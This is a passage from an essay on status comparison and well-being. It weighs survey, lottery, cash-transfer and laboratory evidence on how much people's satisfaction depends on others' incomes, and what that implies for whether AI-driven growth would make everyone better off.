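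Freer, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab*, tested seven such theories. Participants earned money from a task and chose how much of it to spend on digital decals, whose only use was to be seen by other members of their group. People who wanted a certain rank should have spent slightly more than the person they meant to beat, but few did. Instead, spending rose about one for one with the group's average, and a theory based on distances fitted best. Participants who had earned more did not spend noticeably more on decals, which counts against the prediction that display grows with wealth. But people may not care about a decal in a laboratory the way they care about a house.

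Eaton and Eswaran (2009) reach the bleakest result in *Well‐being and Affluence in the Presence of a Veblen Good*. In their models, goods that people buy for display come to dominate the economy as productivity rises. People give up so much leisure to pay for these goods that they end up worse off than before productivity rose. If this happened with AI, the sceptic would be right about well-being, even though people still valued goods for their own sake.

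If a household spends half of its 100 units on pure display, it has 50 left for everything else. Eaton and Matheson (2013), in *Resource allocation, affluence and deadweight loss when relative consumption matters*, show in a similar model that everyone ends up with the same amount of such a good, so nobody benefits from it and all the spending on it is waste. After tenfold growth, display would have to take 95 per cent of the household's spending to leave only 50 units for everything else. To end up worse off than before, the household would have to spend even more on display or work longer hours, and longer hours may not be an option if machines do most of the work.

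Arrow and Dasgupta deny that waste is inevitable. Someone who spends more to look good today saves less and will look worse later. These two effects can cancel out exactly, and they do if well-being follows the formula with θ. Comparison still reduces what people get out of growth, but they could not do better by agreeing to spend less now. The result changes when people choose their working hours. If others can see their consumption but not their leisure, they work and consume more than is good for them. If people compare leisure as strongly as consumption, the problem disappears, and if they compare leisure more strongly, they work too little.

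### Whether one number is enough

A single θ leaves out the possibility that other people's success is encouraging. A young couple may be hurt when a cousin buys a house, but they may also see that people like them can afford one. If the encouragement outweighs the hurt, θ is below zero for them, and they gain more from growth that everyone shares than from growth that only they receive.

Comparison may also work differently for different goods. In *Large Economies with Social Types* (2026), other people's consumption of a good can make a household want more of it or less. A family whose neighbours all buy boats may lose interest in boats, or it may feel that it needs one too, and only the second reaction contributes to an arms race.

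θ can also change as people get richer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) forecasts that as abundance meets more of people's needs, they will buy things more for status than for usefulness. Davis and Wu (2020) used an international survey of values to investigate a similar hypothesis, that the taste for status rises as an economy develops. If θ rises with consumption, the formula can no longer settle whether people have gained, because the answer depends on whether one judges by their old tastes or their new ones.

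Whether people gain also depends heavily on whom they compare themselves with. Suppose a nurse has a θ of 0.5 and her consumption grows fourfold. If she compares herself with colleagues whose consumption has grown tenfold, she gains, because she needs only a 3.2-fold increase to break even. If she starts comparing herself with people at AI companies whose consumption has grown twentyfold, she needs a 4.5-fold increase and is worse off. Frank says that comparisons are mostly local, which would protect her. Some people may compare themselves mainly with their own past, which can make their gains fade but doesn't harm anyone else.

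*Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people's well-being depends on who their friends are. In the least mobile third of US counties, more social mobility, meaning movement up or down from one's parents' position, goes with higher well-being (a correlation of 0.27). In the most mobile third, it goes with slightly lower well-being (−0.08). They suggest that this is because people compare themselves with friends who have more. When ability counts for more than background, a gifted child of poor parents ends up better off than friends from the same street, who feel left behind. In their model, as mobility increases, it keeps raising well-being for longer if people mostly have friends of similar ability. The correlations are weak and there may be other explanations, but if this one is right, two places with the same incomes can differ in well-being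 because of who is friends with whom.

People also differ in how much they mind having less than others, and a promise that everyone will benefit has to cover those who mind most. One person with a θ of 1 gains nothing if everyone's income grows by the same factor, but would gain if their own grew slightly faster than is typical. Two people who compare themselves only with each other are a harder case. If Bill Russell and Wilt Chamberlain had each cared only about being paid more than the other, no amount of growth could have benefited both, whether or not such a wish ought to count. But they would have had to care about nothing else, and Russell presumably also valued what his salary of about $100,000 could buy.

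## Whether raising everyone's income raises everyone's well-being

Growth that everyone shares makes everyone better off unless the comparison weight, θ, is 1. But someone with a θ of 0.9 gets only a tenth of the benefit they would get if they never compared themselves with anyone. Economists estimate θ by asking people how happy or satisfied they are. If a 10 per cent rise in the neighbours' income lowers someone's satisfaction by half as much as a 10 per cent rise in their own income raises it, their θ is 0.5.

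Nobody has run the ideal experiment, which would make everyone in some randomly chosen towns several times richer and question them for decades. The evidence comes instead from national surveys, salary databases, a lottery and cash payments to poor households. Because surveys use different scales, economists usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Someone who rises by one standard deviation from the middle of the population overtakes about a third of it.

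### National trends

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin compared surveys from 19 countries. Within each country, richer people were on average happier than poorer people. But Americans were not clearly happier in 1970 than in 1946, although they had become much richer, and the gap in happiness between rich and poor countries was smaller than he would have expected. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income against what people around them have, so raising everyone's income also raises the standard they judge it by. If that is the whole explanation, θ is close to 1.

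Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the Easterlin paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that this stops above a certain income, and that satisfaction has tended to rise as economies have grown. They also found that twice the income goes with roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more satisfaction, both between countries and within them.

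This similarity matters because a person who is richer than their compatriots has both more goods and a higher relative income, while people in a country that grows richer as a whole get more goods but, on average, no higher relative income. By the formula, national growth therefore gives them only a share 1 − θ of the private benefit. θ is about 0 if national income matters as much as private income, and 1 if national income does not matter at all.

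But the comparison may make θ look too low. Rich countries also tend to have better hospitals and more honest officials, which makes national income look more important than it is. Surveys usually record a person's income for a single year, which may have been unusually good or bad, so private income looks less important than it is. If private income mattered about 40 per cent more than in the survey estimates, θ would be about 0.3 instead of 0.

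Easterlin argued that satisfaction does not rise with economic growth in the long run. In *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010), Easterlin, McVey and colleagues examined 37 countries over periods of at least twelve years and found that satisfaction had not risen faster where economies had grown faster. They agree that satisfaction falls in a recession and recovers afterwards. But when surveys begin in a slump and end in a boom, they argue, researchers mistake the recovery for a lasting gain. Their main example is Eastern Europe, where incomes and satisfaction both collapsed with communism and then rose together.

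The two sides also treat inconsistent surveys differently. Japan was long the best-known case of rapid growth without rising satisfaction. Stevenson and Wolfers point out that the Japanese survey changed its questions several times. In 1964, for instance, the top answer changed from being generally satisfied to being completely satisfied, which fewer people would choose. After allowing for these changes, they find that satisfaction rose during Japan's boom. They have no such explanation for the United States, where average happiness has not risen since the early 1970s. They treat the American case as an exception, while Easterlin treats it as typical.

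Ordinary growth is too slow for either side to settle the matter easily. At 2 per cent a year, incomes rise by about half in twenty years. Even if θ were 0, Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate implies that satisfaction would rise by only about 0.14 standard deviations in that time, and a bad year or a reworded survey question could easily hide a rise that small.

China should be a better test because it grew much faster. *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) found that consumption per person rose about fourfold over those two decades. On Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate, this should have raised satisfaction by about half a standard deviation. Instead, satisfaction fell for roughly the first ten years, then recovered, and ended no higher than it began. Easterlin and his colleagues attribute much of the fall to unemployment and the loss of the secure jobs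 and benefits that state firms had provided. AI may likewise fail to make people happier by making them richer if it also takes their jobs. But China's experience is weak evidence that θ is 1, since comparison is only one of several things that could have cancelled the benefit of growth.

East Germany after reunification is a more encouraging case. In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields attribute 35 to 40 per cent of the rise in average life satisfaction there over the following decade to higher real incomes. But the extra income may have pleased East Germans partly because it brought them closer to West Germans, and the world as a whole has no richer group to catch up with.

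### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Easterlin and his critics agree that richer people are on average more satisfied than poorer people in the same country. Until recently, researchers disagreed about whether day-to-day feelings also keep improving with income at high incomes. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments and found no such limit.

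Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) resolved the dispute in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* by re-examining answers from 33,391 employed American adults. For most people, happiness keeps rising with income up to at least about $500,000 a year, where the data end. For the unhappiest 15 to 20 per cent, it rises until about $100,000 and then levels off. Kahneman and Deaton had mostly detected the pattern in this smaller group because their questions distinguished well between unhappy people but not between happy ones.

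The levelling off matters for a promise that everyone will benefit from AI. The paper suggests that some people with incomes above $100,000 are unhappy because of bereavement, depression or a broken heart. More money may do little for them, whatever their neighbours earn.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended the comparison to people worth millions or billions of dollars. They were considerably more satisfied than people who earn more than $500,000 a year. Researchers have not found an income above which the average person stops benefiting from earning more.

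The differences are modest, however. In the 2023 data, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 is only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. If income causes the whole difference, and equal percentage gains in income add equal amounts of happiness, a tenfold rise in one person's income would raise that person's happiness by about four points. If everyone's income rose tenfold and θ were 0.5, each person would gain about two points.

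These studies cannot show what θ is, because someone with an income of $250,000 both has more money than someone with $15,000 and ranks higher. Happiness may also raise income. To separate the effects of income and rank, researchers need to compare people with similar incomes whose neighbours or colleagues earn different amounts.

### Other people's pay

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) used a survey of thousands of Americans, each interviewed twice about five years apart, and estimated average earnings in each person's area. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness by about as much as a similar fall in the person's own income, which implies that θ is about 1. The effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours.

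Homes tend to cost more where people earn more, so some of what looks like envy could be the cost of competing for a fixed supply of land. But higher prices would hurt unsociable people too, so they cannot easily explain why sociable people minded higher local earnings more. A more serious problem is that surveys measure a person's own income imperfectly. If the true effect of a person's own income were twice the survey estimate, θ would be about 0.5.

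Arrow and Dasgupta's figure of about a third also comes from American surveys, so estimates differ widely even within one country. People also choose where to live, so those with rich neighbours may be unusual in other ways.

An experiment at the University of California avoided the problem of choice. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, e-mailed a random selection of staff at three campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees there about their jobs. They analysed the answers of 6,411 people, about 15 per cent of them academics.

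The e-mail raised the share of employees who had used the site from about 19 per cent to nearly half. Most new users looked up colleagues in their own department. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the e-mail lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also made them 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would very probably look for another job, an increase of about a fifth. People above the median were no more satisfied than before. The lowest-paid quarter accounted for most of the effect.

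Many people who received the e-mail never opened the site. If the e-mail affected only those who did, its effect on them was about 3.6 times the average effect on all recipients, or more than a third of a standard deviation. Card and colleagues regard this as an upper limit for employees in general, because people who care about relative pay were probably more likely to open the site.

The experiment is good evidence that comparison hurts, but we can't use it to estimate θ. Nobody's pay changed, so we can't compare the loss from knowing what others earn with the gain from higher pay. People can also be annoyed about their salary without being less happy with their lives.

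It does cast doubt on the formula, in which people who are ahead gain from comparison as much as people who are behind lose. Ifcher and others found a similar imbalance in *The relative income effect* (2020), an online experiment in which participants learned how many points they and another person had received. Participants were less happy when they had fewer points than the other person, whether or not the points were worth money, but no happier when they had more. If people generally respond this way, a gain from AI that goes mostly to the rich will make others feel worse without giving the rich the pleasure of being ahead.

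Experiments give conflicting evidence about what people compare. At the University of California, employees' pay rank in their department mattered more than how much less they earned than others. Freer and colleagues had laboratory participants buy digital decals and found that theories based on rank alone predicted their behaviour badly. In the model of Allmis and colleagues, people mind how far they fall behind each friend who consumes more, but get no pleasure from consuming more than their friends.

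The difference matters when everyone's income grows by the same factor. A household with 50 units whose neighbour has 60 is 10 units behind. After tenfold growth, it has the same rank and still has five-sixths of what its neighbour has, but it is 100 units behind. This growth leaves the household no worse off by comparison if people care about rank or proportion, but worse off if they care about the number of units. A gap of 100 units seems unlikely to hurt ten times as much as the 10-unit gap did once everyone is ten times richer, but none of these experiments tested this.

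In 2001, Norway's tax records became easy to search online, and anyone could look up a neighbour's income. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Ricardo Perez-Truglia, 2020) used surveys of Norwegians from 1985 to 2013 and found that, after the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people was 29 per cent wider and the gap in life satisfaction was 21 per cent wider. The gaps widened more among people with better internet access, and the paper found no similar change in Germany, where tax records stayed private.

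Perez-Truglia's result allows a rough calculation of θ. Suppose Norwegians could see nothing of one another's incomes before 2001 and everything afterwards. Under the formula, income would have had a weight of 1 − θ before the change, when it mattered only for what it bought, and a weight of 1 afterwards, when it also mattered for comparison. If the later weight is 1.29 times the earlier one, as in the happiness result, θ is about 0.22. The life satisfaction result gives about 0.17. But Norwegians surely had some idea of who was rich before 2001. If they could already make half of the comparisons that matter to them, the happiness result implies a θ of about 0.45. The lower figures are therefore minimums, provided that the formula is right and the website only made comparison easier.

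### Money that nobody earned

If AI companies or governments paid everyone a dividend, people would get money without working for it or being promoted. The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes closer to this than a pay rise does. Every week it draws a postcode, which covers 19 households on average, and pays everyone there who has bought a ticket. One prize is a BMW. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households win, receiving eight months' income on average, and the rest receive nothing.

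Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, questioned lottery winners and their neighbours six months later. The neighbours were no less happy than other people, even though anyone in a winning postcode who hadn't bought a ticket had reason for regret, knowing that a ticket would have won. But *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that non-players who lived next door to winners spent more on cars. They may have wanted to keep up without being unhappy, or the winner's new car may have given them the idea.

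The lottery gives no value for θ either. To calculate θ, one divides the neighbours' loss by the benefit of a person's own gain, but Kuhn and colleagues found no loss among neighbours and no increase in the winners' happiness. This does not show that money is useless, because the expected effect was too small for a survey of this kind to detect. A prize worth eight months' income, spread over twenty years, raises income by about 3 per cent, which on Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate would raise satisfaction by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

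Larger lottery prizes seem to have a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

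In poor villages, researchers can change incomes by much more. The charity GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households in Kenya, and several teams of economists have studied the effects on neighbours. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro reported in *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015) that the recipients' neighbours became less satisfied with their lives. In a 2019 version of the paper, the neighbours' psychological well-being fell by about half as much as the recipients' rose. The loss was entirely in life satisfaction, and the neighbours were not less happy, more stressed or more depressed.

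According to the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing* (2015), The Economist covered the result the day after the date on the paper, and the authors soon revised the paper to mention an earlier randomised trial with similar findings.

Because each recipient has many neighbours, even a small loss to each could outweigh the recipient's gain. If neighbours lose half as much as recipients gain, the formula gives a θ of 1 if a third of households received the money, and 0.5 if two-thirds did. If fewer than a third received it, θ would be above 1, and a village would become less satisfied if everyone's income grew equally. It seems more likely that neighbours were less satisfied because they resented being passed over. When an outsider pays one poor family and not the next, the second family may feel unfairly treated, which is different from minding that others have more. A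 dividend paid to everyone would not cause this resentment.

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a much larger programme. It gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in villages chosen at random from 653 in Kenya. The money came to over 15 per cent of the local economy's yearly output. Households and businesses that received nothing also gained, because the recipients spent money locally. Each dollar increased local economic activity by about $2.50, and prices hardly rose.

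In a 2018 note on this trial, Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues reported that recipients' well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher about ten months after the payments ended. Well-being had also risen among ineligible households in the same villages. Some of these households may still have minded their neighbours' good fortune, but they also gained from the extra trade, and those gains may have outweighed any discomfort. The trial therefore cannot give a value for θ, though it does show that people can feel better off after others have received more than they have.

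By contrast, another Kenyan study, *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children* (Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues, 2023), found some evidence of lower psychological well-being among adults and children in households near recipients, and no lasting economic effects of the programme. The studies may differ because people mind their neighbours' gains less when they gain too. If so, it matters whether AI wealth spreads through local spending or stays with the people who receive it. The villages had shopkeepers and workers who could supply more when demand rose. If the recipients had all wanted the same lakeside plots, their spending would mainly have raised the price.

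Trials that pay whole communities come closest to testing whether everyone can gain at once. *Does money buy happiness?* (2018) reports on regular government payments to women in poor households in rural Zambia. The researchers randomly assigned 90 entire communities, so many recipients lived near other recipients. The payments raised the share of women who said they were happy by 7.5 percentage points after three years (0.19 standard deviations) and by 10 points after four years (0.25 standard deviations).

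In another Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly paid every adult in some villages. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that the payments modestly reduced hunger, illness and depression. If θ were 1 and people compared themselves only with others in their village, the payments would not have improved average well-being. So either θ is below 1 for people this poor, or they also compare themselves with people elsewhere. The first explanation seems likely to be at least partly right, because hunger is unpleasant whether or not the neighbours are hungry.

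It is less clear that such payments help for long in a rich country. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Miller, Rhodes and colleagues report on an American trial that Sam Altman helped to fund. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and improved access to food, but these benefits were short-lived. By the second year, the researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health.

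Comparison with neighbours is unlikely to explain why the effect faded, because most recipients' neighbours were not receiving the money. Recipients may have got used to the money, or they may have had problems that $1,000 a month could not solve.

### What the estimates imply for θ

Five of the results below give at least a rough value of θ, and they disagree widely.

| Evidence | Rough value of θ | Main difficulty |
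|---|---|---|
| Easterlin: national satisfaction does not follow long-run growth | About 1 | Unemployment or habit could also cancel the benefit of growth |
| Stevenson and Wolfers: national and private income matter about equally | About 0 | Rich countries have other advantages, and surveys measure private income badly |
| Luttmer: neighbours' earnings in the United States | About 1 | Surveys measure people's own income badly, and people choose where to live |
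| Perez-Truglia: online tax records in Norway | At least 0.17 to 0.22 | Depends on how much people knew before 2001 |
| Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro: neighbours of cash recipients in Kenya | 0.5 if two-thirds of households were paid, 1 if a third were | Neighbours may resent being passed over |
| Card and colleagues: colleagues' pay in California | None | Nobody's pay changed |
| Kuhn and colleagues: Dutch lottery | None | Neither winners nor neighbours changed in happiness |
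| Egger and colleagues: cash across Kenyan villages | None | Neighbours' own incomes rose as well |

A θ of 0 is hard to reconcile with the Californian and Norwegian results, where people's satisfaction changed although their incomes had not, and a θ of 1 is hard to reconcile with the trials that paid whole communities. Almost any value in between remains possible. People would keep four-fifths of the benefit of shared growth at a θ of 0.2, and only a fifth at 0.8. They would be better off in either case, but AI companies seem to have roughly the first in mind, and the second would probably disappoint most people who had believed them.

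The value of θ may differ between people. The payments in Zambia and Kenya went to people who lacked basic necessities, whereas the evidence for strong comparison comes mostly from Americans and Norwegians, most of whom have them. It is reasonable to expect θ to be lower for a family that is short of food than for one choosing a second car. Every estimate is also an average, so a θ of 0.5 for a whole country could mean that everyone cares moderately about how their income compares with others', or that half the population doesn't care at all and the other half cares only about the comparison. In the second case, growth shared equally would leave half the country no better off.

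### Reasons to distrust the answers

Survey answers can stay the same while people's lives improve. When people rate their lives from 0 to 10, most presumably take 10 to mean something like the best life they can realistically imagine. Suppose a woman in 1950 has 14 units of well-being and imagines that the best life would have 20, so she answers 7. Her granddaughter has 21 units, 50% more, but can imagine a life with 30, so she also answers 7.

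Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to correct for this in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025). They used old American surveys that asked people to rate their past lives as well as their present ones. If people say life has improved since the last survey, but the average rating has not gone up, they are probably using the scale differently. With this correction, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, roughly in line with national income. If the correction is right, much of the Easterlin paradox comes from how people answer surveys, and Easterlin's trends make θ look too high.

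But Prati and Senik's correction depends on people's recollections, and memory is unreliable. People may believe their lives have improved because they know they have become richer, or because they like to think of their lives as a story of progress.

Changing scales could also affect comparisons between neighbours. The Kenyan villagers who rated their lives lower after their neighbours received money, without feeling less happy or more stressed, may just have had a better example of a good life in mind. Luttmer rejected a similar explanation for his own results because his survey's other measures of well-being and behaviour changed in the same direction as the answers about happiness. The Norwegian results include happiness as well as life satisfaction, though people may rate both on a changing scale.

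Another difficulty is that other people's income can be good news. If a junior lawyer learns that the partners at her firm earn a lot, she may look forward to becoming one. In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel. When the next lane starts to move, drivers are pleased at first because they expect to move soon too. They become angry only if their own lane doesn't move.

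In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found that people in Russia in the turbulent 1990s were more satisfied when others with similar education and jobs earned more, presumably because they could see from this what they might earn themselves. Richer neighbours can also help in other ways, such as lending money after a bad harvest. Where this happens, the measured effect of other people's income is the harm from comparison minus these benefits, so the estimate of θ is too low.

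At the University of California, Card and colleagues found that a website listing colleagues' salaries made low-paid employees less satisfied and had little effect on the best paid. If hope had outweighed comparison, low-paid employees would have taken those salaries mainly as a sign of what they could earn, and the website should have pleased them and disappointed the best paid. Someone who has just lost their job to AI has even less reason to see a rich neighbour's income as a sign of what they could earn. This kind of hope may become rarer if people come to live on dividends instead of careers.

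Nobody has observed growth as fast as the AI forecasts imply, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. For everyone's income to rise tenfold in ten years, it would have to grow by about 26 per cent a year. China's fourfold rise in consumption over two decades was about 7 per cent a year, and it came with upheavals that make its effect on well-being hard to isolate. Surveys include people whose incomes differ more than tenfold, but most of them have been rich or poor for a long time, and their neighbours' incomes did not rise along with theirs.

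Very fast growth could be better for people than the estimates suggest. If people take years to get used to each improvement, they may enjoy every new one before the last has become ordinary. But their expectations could also rise faster than their living standards, especially if they can watch on their phones how the richest people use the same technology.

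## Which purchases people judge by comparison with others

Estimates of θ for income average over everything people buy with it. A family may mind having the smallest house in the street but not care whether its smoke alarms are better than the neighbours'. If so, how much it benefits from shared growth depends on whether that growth brings people bigger houses or reduces the number of fires.

### Choosing between imaginary worlds

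One way to compare goods is to ask people what they would give up to be ahead of others. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question described two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they could buy half as much. By the formula with θ, the first world is better for anyone whose θ is above a third.

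They asked similar questions about education, attractiveness, holidays and other things. People cared most about being ahead in attractiveness and in praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in holidays. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that only 20 per cent would rather have one week's holiday when others had none than two weeks when others had four.

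A single question shows only whether a person's θ is above or below a certain value. To estimate θ for each good, Alpizar and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of questions. The students chose the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content, which was meant to take their minds off their own circumstances. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, then about $1,000, and the average person earned 360,000. In society B, the average person earned 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over the series of questions.

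A student who finds the two societies equally good when the grandchild earns 245,000 in B has a θ of 0.5. At that income, moving from A to B divides average income by 1.5 and the grandchild's income by 1.22, the square root of 1.5. For the other goods, the grandchild's employer provided the car, house, insurance or days of holiday, so that the grandchild did not choose the amount.

| | Average θ | Students with θ below 0.25 | Students with θ above 0.75 | A doubling for everyone is worth as much as a private increase of |
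|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.56 | 33% | 47% | 36% |
| Car | 0.55 | 32% | 43% | 37% |
| Income | 0.45 | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| Insurance | 0.41 | 51% | 30% | 51% |
| Holidays | 0.41 | 51% | 31% | 51% |

The order fits Frank's argument, with the things neighbours can see at the top, but the differences are small. Comparison removes a substantial part of the benefit of insurance, which Frank had treated as a good that people hardly compare, and only slightly more than half of the benefit of a better car.

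Few students were close to the averages. For income, 44 per cent had a θ below 0.125 and 31 per cent had a θ of 1 or more. If the second group meant what they said, they would gain nothing from growth that raised everyone's income by the same factor. Some students may have picked a simple rule to get through a hard questionnaire, or answered like the kind of person they wanted to be. Without those who gave the same extreme answer for every good, the average θ is about 0.6 for cars and houses and 0.38 for insurance and holidays, so the gap between the two pairs widens.

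In this model, θ for income is a weighted average of the θ values for particular goods, and the weights depend on how people spend extra money. The average can therefore change even if people's tastes don't. A family that spends a pay rise on a larger house loses more of the benefit when everyone else gets the same rise than a family that spends it on insurance.

The differences between goods also affect how much people waste on display. Alpizar and colleagues calculate that taxes of 31 per cent on cars and 34 per cent on houses would correct for the harm that buyers do to other people's standing, while insurance would need no tax. They treat holidays as the untaxed alternative, so these rates depend on how much people compare their holidays with others'. If θ, the share of a good's value that comes from such comparison, were 0.2 for holidays instead of 0.41, the tax on cars would be 78 per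 cent.

The real figure may well be lower than 0.41. People answering a questionnaire learn exactly how much insurance and holiday everyone else has, which they would rarely know otherwise. Alpizar and colleagues warn that this makes every good equally visible and may inflate their figures for insurance and holidays.

As with Luttmer's neighbours, some apparent concern for status may be worry about competing for things in fixed supply. Someone who earns $100,000 among people who earn $200,000 might reasonably expect to be outbid for a house by the lake, whatever they read about prices in the questionnaire.

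People do not always act as they say they would. According to the University of Vermont, a later survey by Solnick suggests that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", but few participants in Freer and colleagues' decal experiment behaved that way.

### What people buy

Unlike answers to hypothetical questions, spending records show what people actually buy. In *Conspicuous Consumption and Race* (2009), Charles, Hurst and Roussanov used American household surveys to show that Black and Hispanic households spent roughly 30 per cent more on visible goods (clothing, jewellery and cars) than white households with similar long-run incomes. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the incomes of other people of the same race in the same state. White households also spent more on visible goods in states where white people were poorer.

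One explanation for spending on display is that strangers cannot see a person's income, so they guess it from the group the person seems to belong to. Someone from a poorer group has more to gain from showing that the guess is wrong. Unlike keeping up with the neighbours, this explanation implies that people spend *less* on display when others in their group get richer.

In *Trickle-Down Consumption* (2016), Bertrand and Morse compared American states over time and found that when the rich in a state earned more, households further down spent a larger share of their own income. The increase was greatest for visible goods and for things people tend to buy more of as they get richer. They estimate that by the mid-2000s, middle-income households would have saved between 2.6 and 3.2 per cent more if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median. Where top incomes were higher, households below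 the top also reported more financial trouble.

Both results can be right, if people copy those above them and also try not to be mistaken for those below. In that case, gains from AI for poor groups would make display less necessary for their members, although in Hopkins and Kornienko's model people spend more on display when those just below them catch up. Gains for the rich would lead everyone else to spend more. But status may not fully explain what Bertrand and Morse found. Expensive restaurants and shops open where rich people live, and a middle-income family may spend more because there is more to spend on.

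Unlike those two studies, Clément Bellet's *The Paradox of the Joneses* (2017) measured whether people were less happy, in this case with their houses. American suburban houses had become much larger over several decades, yet owners were about as satisfied with them as before. Bellet combined a national housing survey from 1984 to 2009 with records of about three million suburban houses. When builders put up larger houses in a suburb, existing residents became less satisfied with their own houses and more likely to move up to a bigger home and take out new loans.

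This resembles the example of the largest car in town, but at the scale of a country, because the existing owners were dissatisfied even though their houses had not shrunk. Some of the dissatisfaction could have other causes, since a very large house next door can block the light or bring in traffic, and the existing owners also put a lower value on their homes. But if comparison is the main cause, then when robots build everyone a bigger house, people will be less pleased with their houses than one would expect from the extra space.

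People compare themselves with others even without an audience, though having one makes a difference. In the decal experiment, Freer and colleagues let some groups see who had bought what and kept buyers anonymous in others. People spent more, and did so for longer, when others could identify them, but they also bought decals when nobody could. Freer and colleagues also cite a 2018 field experiment by Bursztyn and others on platinum credit cards. Customers wanted the card even when its practical benefits were held constant, and used it mostly where other people could see it.

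### Wanting what others cannot have

In the cases so far, people lose something because others have more. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people also gain something when others go without. In their model, the owner values a good at what they would enjoy from it anyway, plus a fraction, α, of any extra amount it would be worth to the person who most wants it but cannot have it. Suppose the owner of a print would enjoy it at $4 anyway, and it would be worth $10 to the person who most wants one but cannot get it. If α is 0.5, the owner values the print at $7 (4 + 0.5 × 6). If nobody without the print wants it more than the owner does, the owner values it at $4.

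They ran four experiments. In the first, 118 people in a laboratory could bid for a T-shirt made specially for the experiment. The experimenter drew a price at random, and everyone who bid more than that price bought a shirt, so bidders were not competing. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of the group and took the bidding sheets away from one, two or three people. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could take part and $5 when some could not. Average bids rose by $1.69, or nearly 50 per cent.

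A public exclusion like this may also make people feel lucky to have been spared, or think the shirt must be worth having. Imas and Madarász therefore ran two further experiments online, with anonymous participants and a print of a painting by one of the authors. In one, 100 people each made two bids, one for the case where everybody could buy the print and one for the case where a random 40 per cent could not. The median bid was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second.

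In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on the economics of advanced AI, Imas writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled and that the subjects were anonymous. The doubling occurred in the laboratory, where people watched others lose their chance to bid. Among the anonymous buyers online, willingness to pay rose by 50 per cent. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas works, summarises the premium more fairly as "50 percent or more".

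The other online experiment, with 446 people, tested whether scarcity alone was enough to raise bids. Each participant bid on a print three times, for cases in which one, two or three other people might lose the chance to buy it. Among participants who knew that these people wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose by 68 cents, from $3.67, as the number who might miss out went from one to three. Bids did not rise among participants who knew that these people wanted it no more than they did. People therefore paid more if someone else would be disappointed, and not just because the print was rare.

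Among bidders who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, 51 per cent bid more when more people were at risk of exclusion, 29 per cent bid the same and 20 per cent bid less. The bids were small sums for things that nobody needs, and we don't know whether people would behave the same way when buying a house.

Sellers can exploit this motive. In an auction experiment with 274 people and a single T-shirt, barring two people out of six at random raised the average bid about twice as much as enlarging a group from four bidders to six. That gives a business a reason to turn customers away even when it could serve them all, though the reason weakens as production gets cheaper. In the experiment with 100 buyers, turning away 40 per cent of them increased the seller's maximum profit only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. A seller whose prints cost almost nothing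 would have earned more by letting everyone buy, which is mildly encouraging if AI makes most goods very cheap.

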